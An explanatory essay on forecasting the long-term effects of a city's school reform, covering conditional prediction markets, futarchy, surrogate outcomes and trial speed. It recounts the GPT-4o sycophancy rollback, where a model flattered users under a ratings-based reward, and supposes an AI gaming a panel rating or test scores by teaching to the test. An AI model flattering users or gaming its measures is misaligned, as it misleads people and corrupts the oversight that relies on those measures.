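Somebody still has to think of the right questions, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the benchmark does not test this skill. Even a long list of probabilities can leave out what the councillors most need to know. Suppose forecasters give a 50% chance that former pupils earn more and a 50% chance that most of them stay in the city. The chance of both could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on whether the better jobs are in the city or in the capital. The forecasters could estimate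 that chance too if someone asked, but they couldn't tell the councillors how they would feel if the former pupils grew richer and moved away.

The council also can't learn the reform's effect from a single probability. If forecasters put the chance of reaching the 80% target at 58% with the reform, the council still needs their estimate for the same city without it. It can score only one of the two forecasts, because the city will either adopt the reform or not.

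## Do conditional prediction markets show what a decision would cause?

Conditional prediction markets can produce forecasts for the city with and without the reform. Suppose an organiser opens a reform market and a no-reform market, both on whether at least 80% of the city's current six-year-olds will be in work or full-time study at 25. In either market, a contract pays $1 if the city reaches the target and nothing otherwise. Once the council decides, the organiser cancels every trade in the market for the option the council didn't choose and returns the money.

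Someone who sees a 70% chance of reaching the target with the reform will buy reform contracts at any price below 70 cents, which pushes the price up, while more pessimistic people sell, which pushes it down. Suppose the prices settle at 58 cents with the reform and 50 cents without it. If the gap measures the reform's effect, the council learns before converting any schools that the reform would raise the chance by eight percentage points. People have argued for years about whether the gap can be interpreted this way.

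### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The best-known plan for using such markets is futarchy. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson describes it as a form of government in which "we would vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and have it calculated after the fact. A proposal would become law when betting markets clearly indicated that it would raise expected welfare.

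Hanson observes that governments often adopt policies that hurt nearly everyone, even though some people understood the harm beforehand. Putting those people in charge wouldn't work, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market pays anyone who can correct a mistaken price, and people who overrate their knowledge lose money until they stop. Hanson cites orange juice futures, which improved on government weather forecasts, and bets on Hewlett-Packard's printer sales, which beat the company's own forecasts. But those traders were predicting events that their prices did not determine.

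### When the choice itself carries news

Suppose the council scores school systems from 0 to 100, and the present timetable is certain to score 60. The new timetable is equally likely to score 100 or 0, so its expected score is 50. Before the vote, the council privately learns which score the new timetable would get, and adopts it only if that score is 100. A contract pays the eventual score in dollars.

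Traders know how this council decides. They get their money back if the council rejects the new timetable, and the contract pays $100 if the council adopts it, so the price will be close to $100. The contract for the present timetable trades at $60. The gap suggests that the new timetable adds 40 points to the score, but adopting it regardless would lower the average score by 10.

The $100 price is an accurate forecast of what happens when this council adopts the timetable. The council also decides well, with an average score of 80. The problem arises when someone mistakes the gap for the timetable's effect. A neighbouring city might copy the reform because of the price, without the council's private information, and average 50. Less reliable information reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the council's information is right 80% of the time, the price is still $80.

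Statisticians distinguish between the chance of an outcome given that someone is seen to make a choice, P(outcome | choice), and the chance if the choice is imposed, P(outcome | do(choice)). Conditional markets estimate the first, but a council deciding what to do normally wants the second. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example from 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. In a market that used internet points, the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Those prices are consistent with traders expecting the no-fly zone to cause clashes that would escalate, but also with traders thinking that declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

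Conditional prices can misrepresent a decision's effect even when traders understand what causes what. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an example with seven equally likely futures for a US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Everybody in the example knows that the winner has no influence on whether North Korea launches a nuclear attack. Clinton wins in three of the futures and Bush in four, and each group contains one attack. Conditional prices therefore put the risk at 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, although imposing either president would leave it at 2/7. The prices differ because Clinton wins more often in the futures where Kim Jong Un stays in power, and attacks happen only in those futures.

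A school reform could easily have such a common cause. If the council can afford the reform only when a large employer moves to the city, traders will infer from the reform's adoption that the employer is coming, and they will expect more 25-year-olds to have jobs even if the timetable has no effect.

### A fundamental flaw or a minor one

Dynomight later called this problem futarchy's fundamental flaw. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices can be badly biased, but only when traders set the price before new information appears and someone then decides based on that information. Hanson has discussed this as "decision selection bias" since 1999.

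The two sides agree about what happened when Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Twenty-four hours before the markets closed, the organiser would reveal which kind coin B was, then flip whichever coin had the higher price at closing and pay $1 for heads. Before the reveal, everyone knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, but traders bid coin B far higher. They were right to do so, because they would get their money back if B turned out to be the tails coin and its price collapsed, and would be paid $1 if it was the heads coin.

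By the close, the prices reflected what each flip would cause, but a decision maker who had acted on the earlier prices would have chosen the worse coin. To remove the gap between price and decision, Hanson advises letting officials with private information trade, so that the price already includes what they know, and having them announce a decision just before they take it. When the date is uncertain, he advises running a market before every possible decision point, with "wait" as one of the options.

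A city council could easily announce its votes, and could hold markets before each annual budget on adopting, rejecting and waiting. Letting officials bet is harder because the head of the schools department, for example, would be making money from a decision they were helping to make. Many cities would treat that as a conflict of interest. If officials didn't bet, the council would have to publish everything it knows before the final prices form.

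### Letting the price decide

A council could also bind itself to choose whichever option has the higher price. Its private information would then not influence the choice, and Anders_H argues that this commitment gives the correct causal prices in theory.

Other traders' information still matters. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worth nothing, and a study due next week will show which. Its contract may trade near $100 today, because if the study is bad, the price will fall, the plan will be rejected and the organiser will refund the bets. If no study is coming, nobody should pay even $90, because if the plan were adopted, the buyer would own a contract worth $10 on average. Prices of unlikely options can therefore be far too high while the price that triggers a decision remains sensible. A council could trust the market's choice of plan more than its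 prices for the rejected plans.

A harsher critique describes futarchy as parasitic, because it holds that traders can create the confounding themselves. Suppose the city's economy is equally likely to be strong, which gives a welfare score of 100, or weak, which gives 50. Someone proposes a lavish monument that would lower the score by 5 either way. If traders come to believe that a monument gets approved 70% of the time in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one, then

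expected score if approved = 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80

expected score if rejected = 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65.

The monument wins by 15 points even though everyone knows it does harm. A trader who sold monument contracts because of that harm would lose money on average, since approval would coincide with good times. Similarly, a useful rescue package could be rejected because approving it would signal a crisis.

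The example works only while traders can still learn something about the economy from the monument's approval. If everyone can see in the last minute of trading that the monument will pass, they learn nothing more from its passing, and the expected scores move back towards 70 with the monument and 75 without it. Hanson's ordering argument therefore has some force here too. But real markets rarely make a close decision obvious before trading ends, and the critique is probably strongest when information is scattered among traders, which is also when a market would be most useful.

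### Honest traders and manipulators

Even without confounding, a trader may profit by steering the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. Current prices imply a 60% chance for A and 80% for B, but an expert thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert trades honestly, the manager hires B, cancels the bets on A, and pays the expert nothing for correcting A's price. The expert does better by raising A's price to 70% and also pushing B's price below that. The manager then hires A, the weaker developer, so the expert can profit from the bets on A and loses nothing on the false bets on B, which are cancelled.

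Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that when the decision maker always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule of the usual kind makes honesty the best policy for each expert in such a market. Chen and colleagues extend the result by showing that honest reporting can be each expert's best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices. The organiser then divides the reward by that chance. If an option has probability *d* of being chosen and a correction to its forecast deserves a payment of *s*, the expert gets *s*/*d* when it is chosen, and so expects *d* × *s*/*d* = *s*. Because the expected reward doesn't depend on which option is chosen, an expert gains nothing by steering the decision. But a $10 correction to an option with a 1% chance pays $1,000 if that option is chosen, and as the chance approaches zero, the organiser's largest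 possible loss grows without limit.

In practice, manipulation by disinterested traders may be less of a problem. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) showed online participants how many black balls two urns contained and let them trade on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. The organiser then drew from the urn with the higher price. Participants manipulated prices when they traded alone, but not when there was a second trader who might spoil the manipulation. A rule that sometimes picked the lower-priced urn led to more wrong decisions than always picking the higher-priced one.

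The participants earned about $2.50 each and had no stake in which urn was chosen, whereas a company hoping to sell the city its new school software would have a very large stake in the decision. The experiment also left out hidden information of the kind that moved the new timetable's price to $100, so the council can learn little from it about confounding.

### Settling a few bets at random

The same fix works for confounded prices. Dynomight suggests that the decision maker roll a twenty-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, using the prices as advice. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss determines the decision. Because traders get paid only when the choice is random, they bet on what the choice causes rather than what it reveals. In the earlier example, the new timetable's price would fall from $100 to $50.

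The drawback is that the council has to let a coin decide about its schools one time in twenty, and half of those times the coin will go against its judgement. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects to this need to take actions that look worse, and proposes proxy forecasts as a way to avoid it.

The die also reduces traders' expected profits. Bets on the reform stand only when the die shows 20 and the coin chooses the reform, which happens one time in forty. Suppose a trader's research shows that a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents. Normally, 1,000 contracts would cost $500 and bring an expected profit of $100. With the die, the expected profit falls to $2.50, and the trader would need to buy 40,000 contracts for $20,000 to expect $100 again. If the council used a thousand-sided die to make random decisions rarer, nobody would do the research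 unless the organiser paid enormous subsidies.

Organisers who run many markets together can spread this cost, because traders can use the same money to bet in all of them if only a few will settle. Dynomight imagines a research funder that opens markets on a hundred expensive trials, runs five chosen at random, refunds the bets on the rest, and uses the prices to pick ten more to fund. A city with one school system can't spread the cost this way because it doesn't have a hundred reforms to pool.

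Rare settlement also makes manipulation cheap for anyone who wants a particular decision. Suppose the software company would earn $1 million from the reform, and the council follows the prices whenever the die doesn't show 20. If the company holds the reform's price up, it gains a 95% chance of the contract, worth $950,000 on average. Its false bets settle only one time in forty, so it could lose up to $38 million each time they settle and still break even on average. Honest traders would need similar sums to push the price back, and they too would collect only one time in forty.

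### Markets that have made decisions

Hanson called futarchy untried, but some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) now use it. These are cryptocurrency organisations whose members hold tokens and govern through software. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026 by Galaxy, a firm that invests in digital assets, counts 22 DAOs in which decision markets govern a total of $50.5 million.

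Most of this activity runs through MetaDAO, whose markets compare the price of an organisation's token if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. In June 2026, holders of the ZKFG token used these markets to decide on a plan to buy them out. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*, after three days and $647,450 of trading, the token was priced at $0.1614 if the plan passed and $0.1545 if it failed, a difference of about 4.5%, and the plan went through. Earlier, a plan to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at 30–40% below the going price failed in MetaDAO's own market, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*.

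Both decisions look sensible, but they were easy to judge because a buyout puts a fairly definite value on a token, and selling new tokens cheaply dilutes existing ones. Nobody observed the token's price under the rejected alternatives, so these cases can't show that the price gaps were right. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* adds that the method seems useful only for decisions large enough to move the price.

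The trial that Optimism, a blockchain project, ran in spring 2025 is more informative because it included a comparison. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters using play money picked five of 22 applicants as a group, and the project's usual grants council picked five from the same list. Every winner would receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens, with the aim of increasing the money deposited with each applicant on a group of linked blockchains over 84 days.

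The market and the council each picked five applicants, two of them the same. The market's other three attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's other three. Nearly all of that difference came from one applicant, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also picked the worst performer on either list. Traders had predicted combined growth of $239 million for their five, and the result was about $200 million lower. Their favourite, with a predicted gain of $59 million, gained nothing. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged wild forecasts because nobody could lose anything. A critic in the discussion called the council a poor comparison, saying that its members had worked from little more than a list of names. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual process.

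None of this shows what the grants caused. In a follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared applicants just above and below the market's cut-off, where predictions were almost identical but only those above it got a grant. Recipients seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each applicant's earlier growth. This may be partly because traders estimated how much each applicant would grow with a grant, and the market ranked applicants by that figure without subtracting the growth expected without one. An applicant that was already growing fast would therefore rank high even if the grant made no difference.

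### Nineteen years until the payout

The Optimism bets settled in 84 days, but bets on today's six-year-olds would take nineteen years to settle. If safe bonds pay 4% a year, even a contract certain to pay a dollar then would sell for about 47 cents now. An organiser can remove this distortion by investing the stakes and adding the returns to the payout.

Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price in a market that takes nineteen years to settle. Someone who pays 58 cents for a contract worth 70 expects an extra gain of 21%. That is an excellent return if the market settles next year, but over nineteen years it comes to about 1% a year, on a risky bet that ties up their money.

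Traders could sell before the outcome is known. Once the council had adopted the reform, its contracts would become ordinary bets on the pupils' future, and good attendance figures in year 2 might raise their price. But traders would then profit by guessing what other traders will believe in year 2, which may have little to do with how the pupils turn out. Designs that pay traders according to later forecasts instead of the outcome have the same weakness as reciprocal scoring. The council would get a price early enough to use, but when the outcome is so far off, that price can hardly be better than the traders' own forecasts.

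### Betting on whether people will be glad

Someone must also choose what the contracts measure. Hanson argues in BBC Focus (2009) that citizens keep control of national goals as long as they can decide, after a policy has run, how well it worked. Yet he concedes in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that legislators would make errors in defining welfare. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a handful of people in a DAO might settle the values built into a market, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024), a talk from Butter, the company that ran Optimism's markets, still lists "Who defines objectives?" among the open research questions.

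The councillors could learn nothing about how they would react to the half-emptied town from the price of contracts on work and study at 25, even if that price were correct. The organiser could instead let people bet on that reaction. In year 19, a panel of 100 randomly chosen residents and former pupils, including those who had moved away, would study how the city's 25-year-olds live and say whether the council had chosen well. A contract would pay one cent for each member who said yes. If it traded at 35 cents in the reform market, the council would know before the first school converted that traders expected widespread regret, even if no councillor could yet say what was wrong.

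The two markets would be hard to compare, however. Suppose the reform contract trades at 70 cents and the no-reform contract at 75. Both prices would indicate that people are mostly content with the choice their city made, and the five-cent difference would not measure the effect of the reform. The prices would measure the same thing if both panels instead rated the lives of the city's young adults from 0 to 100. Even then, the reform might change the raters' standards. A school system that taught its pupils to think well of it would get higher ratings, so an AI that designed schools to do well in such a market would have a reason to include that teaching.

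Reconvening a panel of today's councillors in year 19 would avoid some of this, because they grew up under the old schools. But they too will have lived with the reform by then, and whether people continue to endorse their own choices is a separate empirical question. The price also wouldn't show the traders' reasons. A council that saw a price of 35 cents would have to ask the sellers what they expected to go wrong, and the sellers would have little reason to answer until they had finished selling.

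## Can early measurements stand in for outcomes that take years?

At the end of year 2, the council can test how well its eight-year-olds read, so it doesn't need traders or forecasters to estimate this. It still has to work out what the scores imply about the same children at 25. Scores used in this way are called a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers use one when they measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, because finding out whether it extends patients' lives takes much longer.

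A surrogate that has predicted the later outcome well in the past can still be badly wrong, as a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s showed.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that can kill within minutes. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed they would save lives.

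The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduces deaths, by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment succeeded on the early measurement. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers had already stopped this part of the trial because of the deaths.

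The drugs removed a warning sign but also harmed patients in a way the researchers could not identify at the time. Doctors who checked only the heart rhythm would have counted many of the patients who died as successes. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that it held for them.

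### Converting a test score into earnings

Economists have developed a more careful way to use early measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into a single prediction of the late outcome. They need two sets of data. One covers people from the past, whose early measurements and late outcomes are both on record. The other comes from a trial of the new measure, where only the early measurements exist so far. The method has three steps:

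1. In the past data, learn to predict the late outcome from the early measurements.
2. Use this rule to predict the late outcome of everyone in the trial, with or without the treatment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

In symbols, the surrogate index is

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], calculated from the past data,

and in a simple randomised trial the estimated effect is

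average μ(*S*, *X*) of the treated − average μ(*S*, *X*) of the untreated.

*Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the early measurements, and *X* is what researchers knew about each person beforehand, such as their parents' income. E[*Y* | …] means the average of *Y* among people with the values given after the bar.

Suppose the city's records of earlier pupils give the rule

earnings at 25 = 20,000 + 200 × reading score at eight,

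with scores from 0 to 100. The council draws lots to decide which schools convert first. At the end of year 2, eight-year-olds average 55 in the reformed schools and 50 in the others. Their predicted earnings are 31,000 and 30,000, so the index puts the reform's effect at 1,000 a year, seventeen years before these children turn 25.

### Three assumptions

The estimate is right on average if the three conditions below hold. *W* indicates whether a person received the treatment. *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are that person's late outcomes with and without it, and *S*(1) and *S*(0) are their early measurements with and without it. ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

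- Random assignment: *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X*. Among children with the same background, attending a reformed school has nothing to do with how well they would have done anyway. A lottery ensures this, but letting keen head teachers volunteer does not.
- Surrogacy: *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. Once researchers know a child's background and early scores, learning that the child attended a reformed school doesn't help them predict the child's earnings. This requires the reform to have no effect on earnings except through the early measurements. The heart drugs violated this assumption.
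- Comparability: *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, where *P* shows whether someone belongs to the past data or the trial. A score of 55 must go with the same earnings for today's children as it did for earlier ones with the same background.

Teaching to the test violates the surrogacy assumption. Suppose the AI's plan gains the same five points by drilling pupils on the kinds of questions on the test. The index again predicts an extra 1,000 a year, even though a drilled child who scores 55 reads no better than an undrilled child who scores 50.

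Athey and colleagues recommend using several measurements, including several tests, to reduce this problem. Suppose the city also gives an unannounced oral test, and its records give the rule 20,000 + 80 × written score + 120 × oral score. A reform that improves reading might raise both scores by five points, and the index would still predict a gain of 1,000. Drilling would raise only the written score, so the predicted gain would fall to 400. That is closer to the true effect of zero, but it is still too high because the rule is based on earlier pupils, whose higher written scores reflected better reading.

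An early result can also mislead when people reach it for different reasons. In the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, David McKenzie gives an example based on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. To put numbers on it, suppose that out of 100 women, 30 always work, 20 work only while they have a subsidy, and 50 never work. The subsidy raises employment at age 23 from 30% to 50%. In the past data, everyone who worked at 23 also worked at 30, because only the women who always work had jobs at 23. The index therefore predicts that the subsidy will raise employment at 30 by 20 percentage points. The true effect is zero, because the 20 women stop working when the subsidy ends.

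Another problem is that the school reform continues after the council tests the children. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, point out that a permanent change continues to affect people after the early measurement, which violates the usual surrogacy assumption. The eight-year-olds have ten more years of reformed schooling ahead. If the new timetable helps young children read but bores teenagers, the scores at age eight won't reflect the boredom.

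The council can't easily check for such effects. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that effects that bypass the surrogate are common in practice, and that testing surrogacy directly requires data that include both the treatment and the late outcome. If the city already had those data, it would have little need for the index.

### Eighteen months in place of nine years

Researchers can test the method on old trials by hiding the late results and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people took part in the programme and 1,040 formed the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated the link between early and late employment from 13,725 people in three other parts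 of California, ignoring which of them had been in the programme.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Index's estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

An official who expected the effect from the first six quarters to last would have predicted almost twice the true effect. The index allowed for the effect fading and came within 0.3 points of the true figure. Athey and colleagues also report that the index's standard errors were 35% lower than those from the full nine years of results. The index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out the chance events that affect people's later employment.

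The result is impressive, but the task was easier than the city's. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so nearly a third of the 6.4 points came from data the researchers already had when they made the prediction. They also used employment to predict employment, whereas the city's eight-year-olds have no earnings to predict from. And the researchers needed the nine-year results to learn that six quarters were enough and three were not.

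They also tested the assumptions. With six quarters of data, knowing who had been in the programme no longer helped to predict employment, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with similar backgrounds and early records. This had little effect on the estimate, because the error largely cancelled out between the two groups. But without the comparability assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points, so most of the estimate's precision came from that assumption.

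Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of indices that have worked, so that a new job-training programme could use an index that had already predicted the results of many others. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) explains that an accurate prediction in one trial does not guarantee accurate predictions in others, so the library would need many trials for each index.

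### Nine trials, and effects that came out too small

A broader test gave less encouraging results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the method to nine trials in poorer countries, including cash grants in Uganda, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy for mothers in Pakistan. The late outcomes came five to twenty years after the treatment. The true effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated them by about 0.05, so its estimates were typically about half the true benefit.

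The index's estimate was too low, and its standard errors averaged 52% of those from the real long-term results. A council that trusted the narrow margin of error could reject a worthwhile reform.

Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons for the underestimates. The early surveys missed some of the ways the treatments helped. For example, deworming might raise a child's later income through social skills as well as schooling, and an index that includes only schooling would miss the effect of social skills. Prediction methods also tend to pull their estimates towards the average, which shrinks the estimated difference between the two groups.

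The researchers found no clear relationship between how accurately an index predicts individuals' outcomes and how well it works. For example, family wealth may predict a child's income very well, but it won't help to estimate the effect of a treatment that leaves family wealth unchanged.

Bernard and colleagues propose treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This holds only on average, because the errors varied a good deal from case to case and some estimates were too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes one way the index can overestimate the effect. Suppose earlier pupils who read well at eight went on to advanced classes, which also raised their earnings. In the index, the whole gain counts as an effect of reading. If the number of places in those classes is fixed, a reform that produces more good readers won't get more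 pupils into them, and the real gain will be smaller than predicted. So the council can't simply double the index to correct it.

### Two weeks of clicks

Online companies have far more experience with early measurements than any city. They run A/B tests, which randomly show users different versions of a product. Most tests last two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities to collect what the industry has learned about predicting later effects. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results led to the same decision as the two-month results 95% of the time.

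Sometimes, though, the effect reverses over time. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people fewer notifications, the time they spent on it fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year.

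The experts thought such reversals were rare but overrepresented in published work because they make interesting stories. They acknowledged that there is little systematic evidence. Companies usually stop a test that begins badly, so they rarely learn whether it would have recovered. Even if the 95% figure is typical, a company that makes thousands of small, reversible changes can tolerate a few wrong decisions much more easily than a city that redesigns its schools once.

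The experts preferred simple early measurements to elaborate indices that managers can't interpret, and agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. They also warned that an index learned from one kind of change can mislead when a company applies it to another. For example, people who use an app on day 7 may be more likely to still use it on day 60. If the company starts sending a notification every seventh day, more people will open the app on day 7, but they may be no more likely to stay.

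OpenAI made a similar mistake with a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later, because the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well.

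The update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses as a measure in its A/B tests. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, flattery improves both the training reward and the test result. OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hindsight training is meant to correct the same reliance on short-term feedback.

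The testers' unease was also an early measurement, and a better one than the numbers. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the numbers look good. In this case, it could at least restore the old model in about a day.

### Breast screening, one result at a time

In a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, early measurements correctly indicated the direction of the later outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every image. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) says that a 2023 paper reported a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload with AI, and that another interim analysis found that AI detected 29% more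 cancers.

Neither figure showed that women were better off. A lower workload benefits the hospital, and the extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The number of interval cancers should fall if AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, and rise if it distracts radiologists from tumours they would otherwise have noticed.

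Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports that women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers had to follow them for two years before analysing the data on interval cancers, and they published the result in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI was not appreciably worse, which was the trial's aim. Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which would take even longer to count.

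The contrast with the heart drugs suggests that a surrogate deserves more trust when a treatment can affect the outcome in only a few ways and researchers can measure them. A drug circulates through the whole body and can cause harm that a heart monitor won't show. AI in screening changes who reads an image, so it can affect a woman's health mainly through the cancers it finds or misses and the false alarms it raises, all of which researchers can count. In the nine development trials, the index's typical error was also smaller for simple treatments than for complex ones (0.059 against 0.107 standard deviations), though there were too few treatments to rule out chance. A school reform is on the complex side because it changes what children learn, who teaches them, when they sleep and who their friends are.

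### What a reading score will be worth

Even if the council measured all of this, it would still need the link between early scores and later earnings to stay the same. Everyone whose earnings at 25 are already known was eight at least seventeen years ago, and AI could change which skills employers pay for. A simulation calibrated on the city's records has the same weakness as the index.

Not every change would matter. If AI raised everyone's pay at 25 by 10,000 regardless of how well they read, the errors would again cancel out and the estimated effect would still be 1,000. The trouble comes if the value of each point changes. In the simple version with one reading test, the error is

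(old value of a point − new value of a point) × gain in points.

If AI takes over much of the reading and writing that employers now pay for, a point might be worth 50 a year instead of 200, and the five-point gain would add 250. If good readers turn out to be the people who get most out of AI, a point might be worth 300 and the gain would add 1,500. The council would see the same test scores in year 2 in both cases, so its lottery can show that the reform adds five points but not what those points will be worth. The larger the early gain, the larger the error that a change in the job market could cause.

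The nine development trials largely avoided this problem because Bernard and colleagues learned the link from each trial's own control group, which aged alongside the treated group. The index still missed about half of the effect. The city would face the same errors and would also have to learn the link from an older generation.

The council can at least watch for changes in the link, because another group of former pupils turns 25 every year. If a point was worth 200 to those who turned 25 five years ago but is worth 150 to those turning 25 now, the council should lower its estimate and expect the value to keep changing. It could also look at 19-year-olds who have just started work, since a change in what employers want from beginners would probably show up among them first.

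More recent data can also replace part of the old link if the city predicts earnings at 25 in steps. It could predict scores at fifteen from scores at eight, work at nineteen from scores at fifteen, and earnings at 25 from work at nineteen. It could learn the first step from today's fifteen-year-olds, who were eight only seven years ago. But each step would need its own version of the surrogacy assumption, and the last would still reflect today's job market, seventeen years before these children turn 25.

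## Do faster trials and small pilots show what full-scale change will do?

If the council distrusts early measurements, it could use AI to speed up the real experiment, but this would save at most three of the 22 years between approving the reform and acting on adult results. Those three years are spent on teacher training, data analysis and the council's own deliberations. The other nineteen would remain because the children have to go through school and start working.

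### What more participants can and can't do

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, shows how quickly a trial can produce a result when the outcome comes quickly. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020. Doctors entered a few facts about each patient on a website, which assigned a treatment at random. The main outcome was whether the patient died within 28 days. In June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who got usual care.

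The trial needed to be large. With that many patients, chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 1.1 percentage points, so a gap of 2.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth as many, chance would typically shift the difference by about 3.6 points, which could easily explain the same gap. The trial's size also helped to show who benefited. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, but there was no sign of a benefit for patients who didn't need oxygen.

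Roughly,

time to a result = participants needed ÷ participants enrolled per day + time the outcome takes.

Suppose a drug trial needs 6,000 patients and measures the outcome 28 days after each one enrols. If it enrols 100 a day, it takes 60 + 28 = 88 days, and if it enrols ten a day, it takes 628. Faster enrolment saves most of the time because the outcome takes only 28 days. Suppose instead that a school trial needs 5,000 pupils and measures the outcome at age 25. If one city enrols 1,000 six-year-olds a year, the last group starts in year 5 and turns 25 at the end of year 23. If several cities enrolled all 5,000 in year 1, the results would come at the end of year 19. Enrolling a million pupils that year would make the results more precise but no earlier.

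### Two views of how far AI can speed up experiments

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could give biology the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He imagines AI designing and directing experiments as well as analysing their data. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once. Trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work, so they could also get shorter if AI finds better treatments. A trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients.

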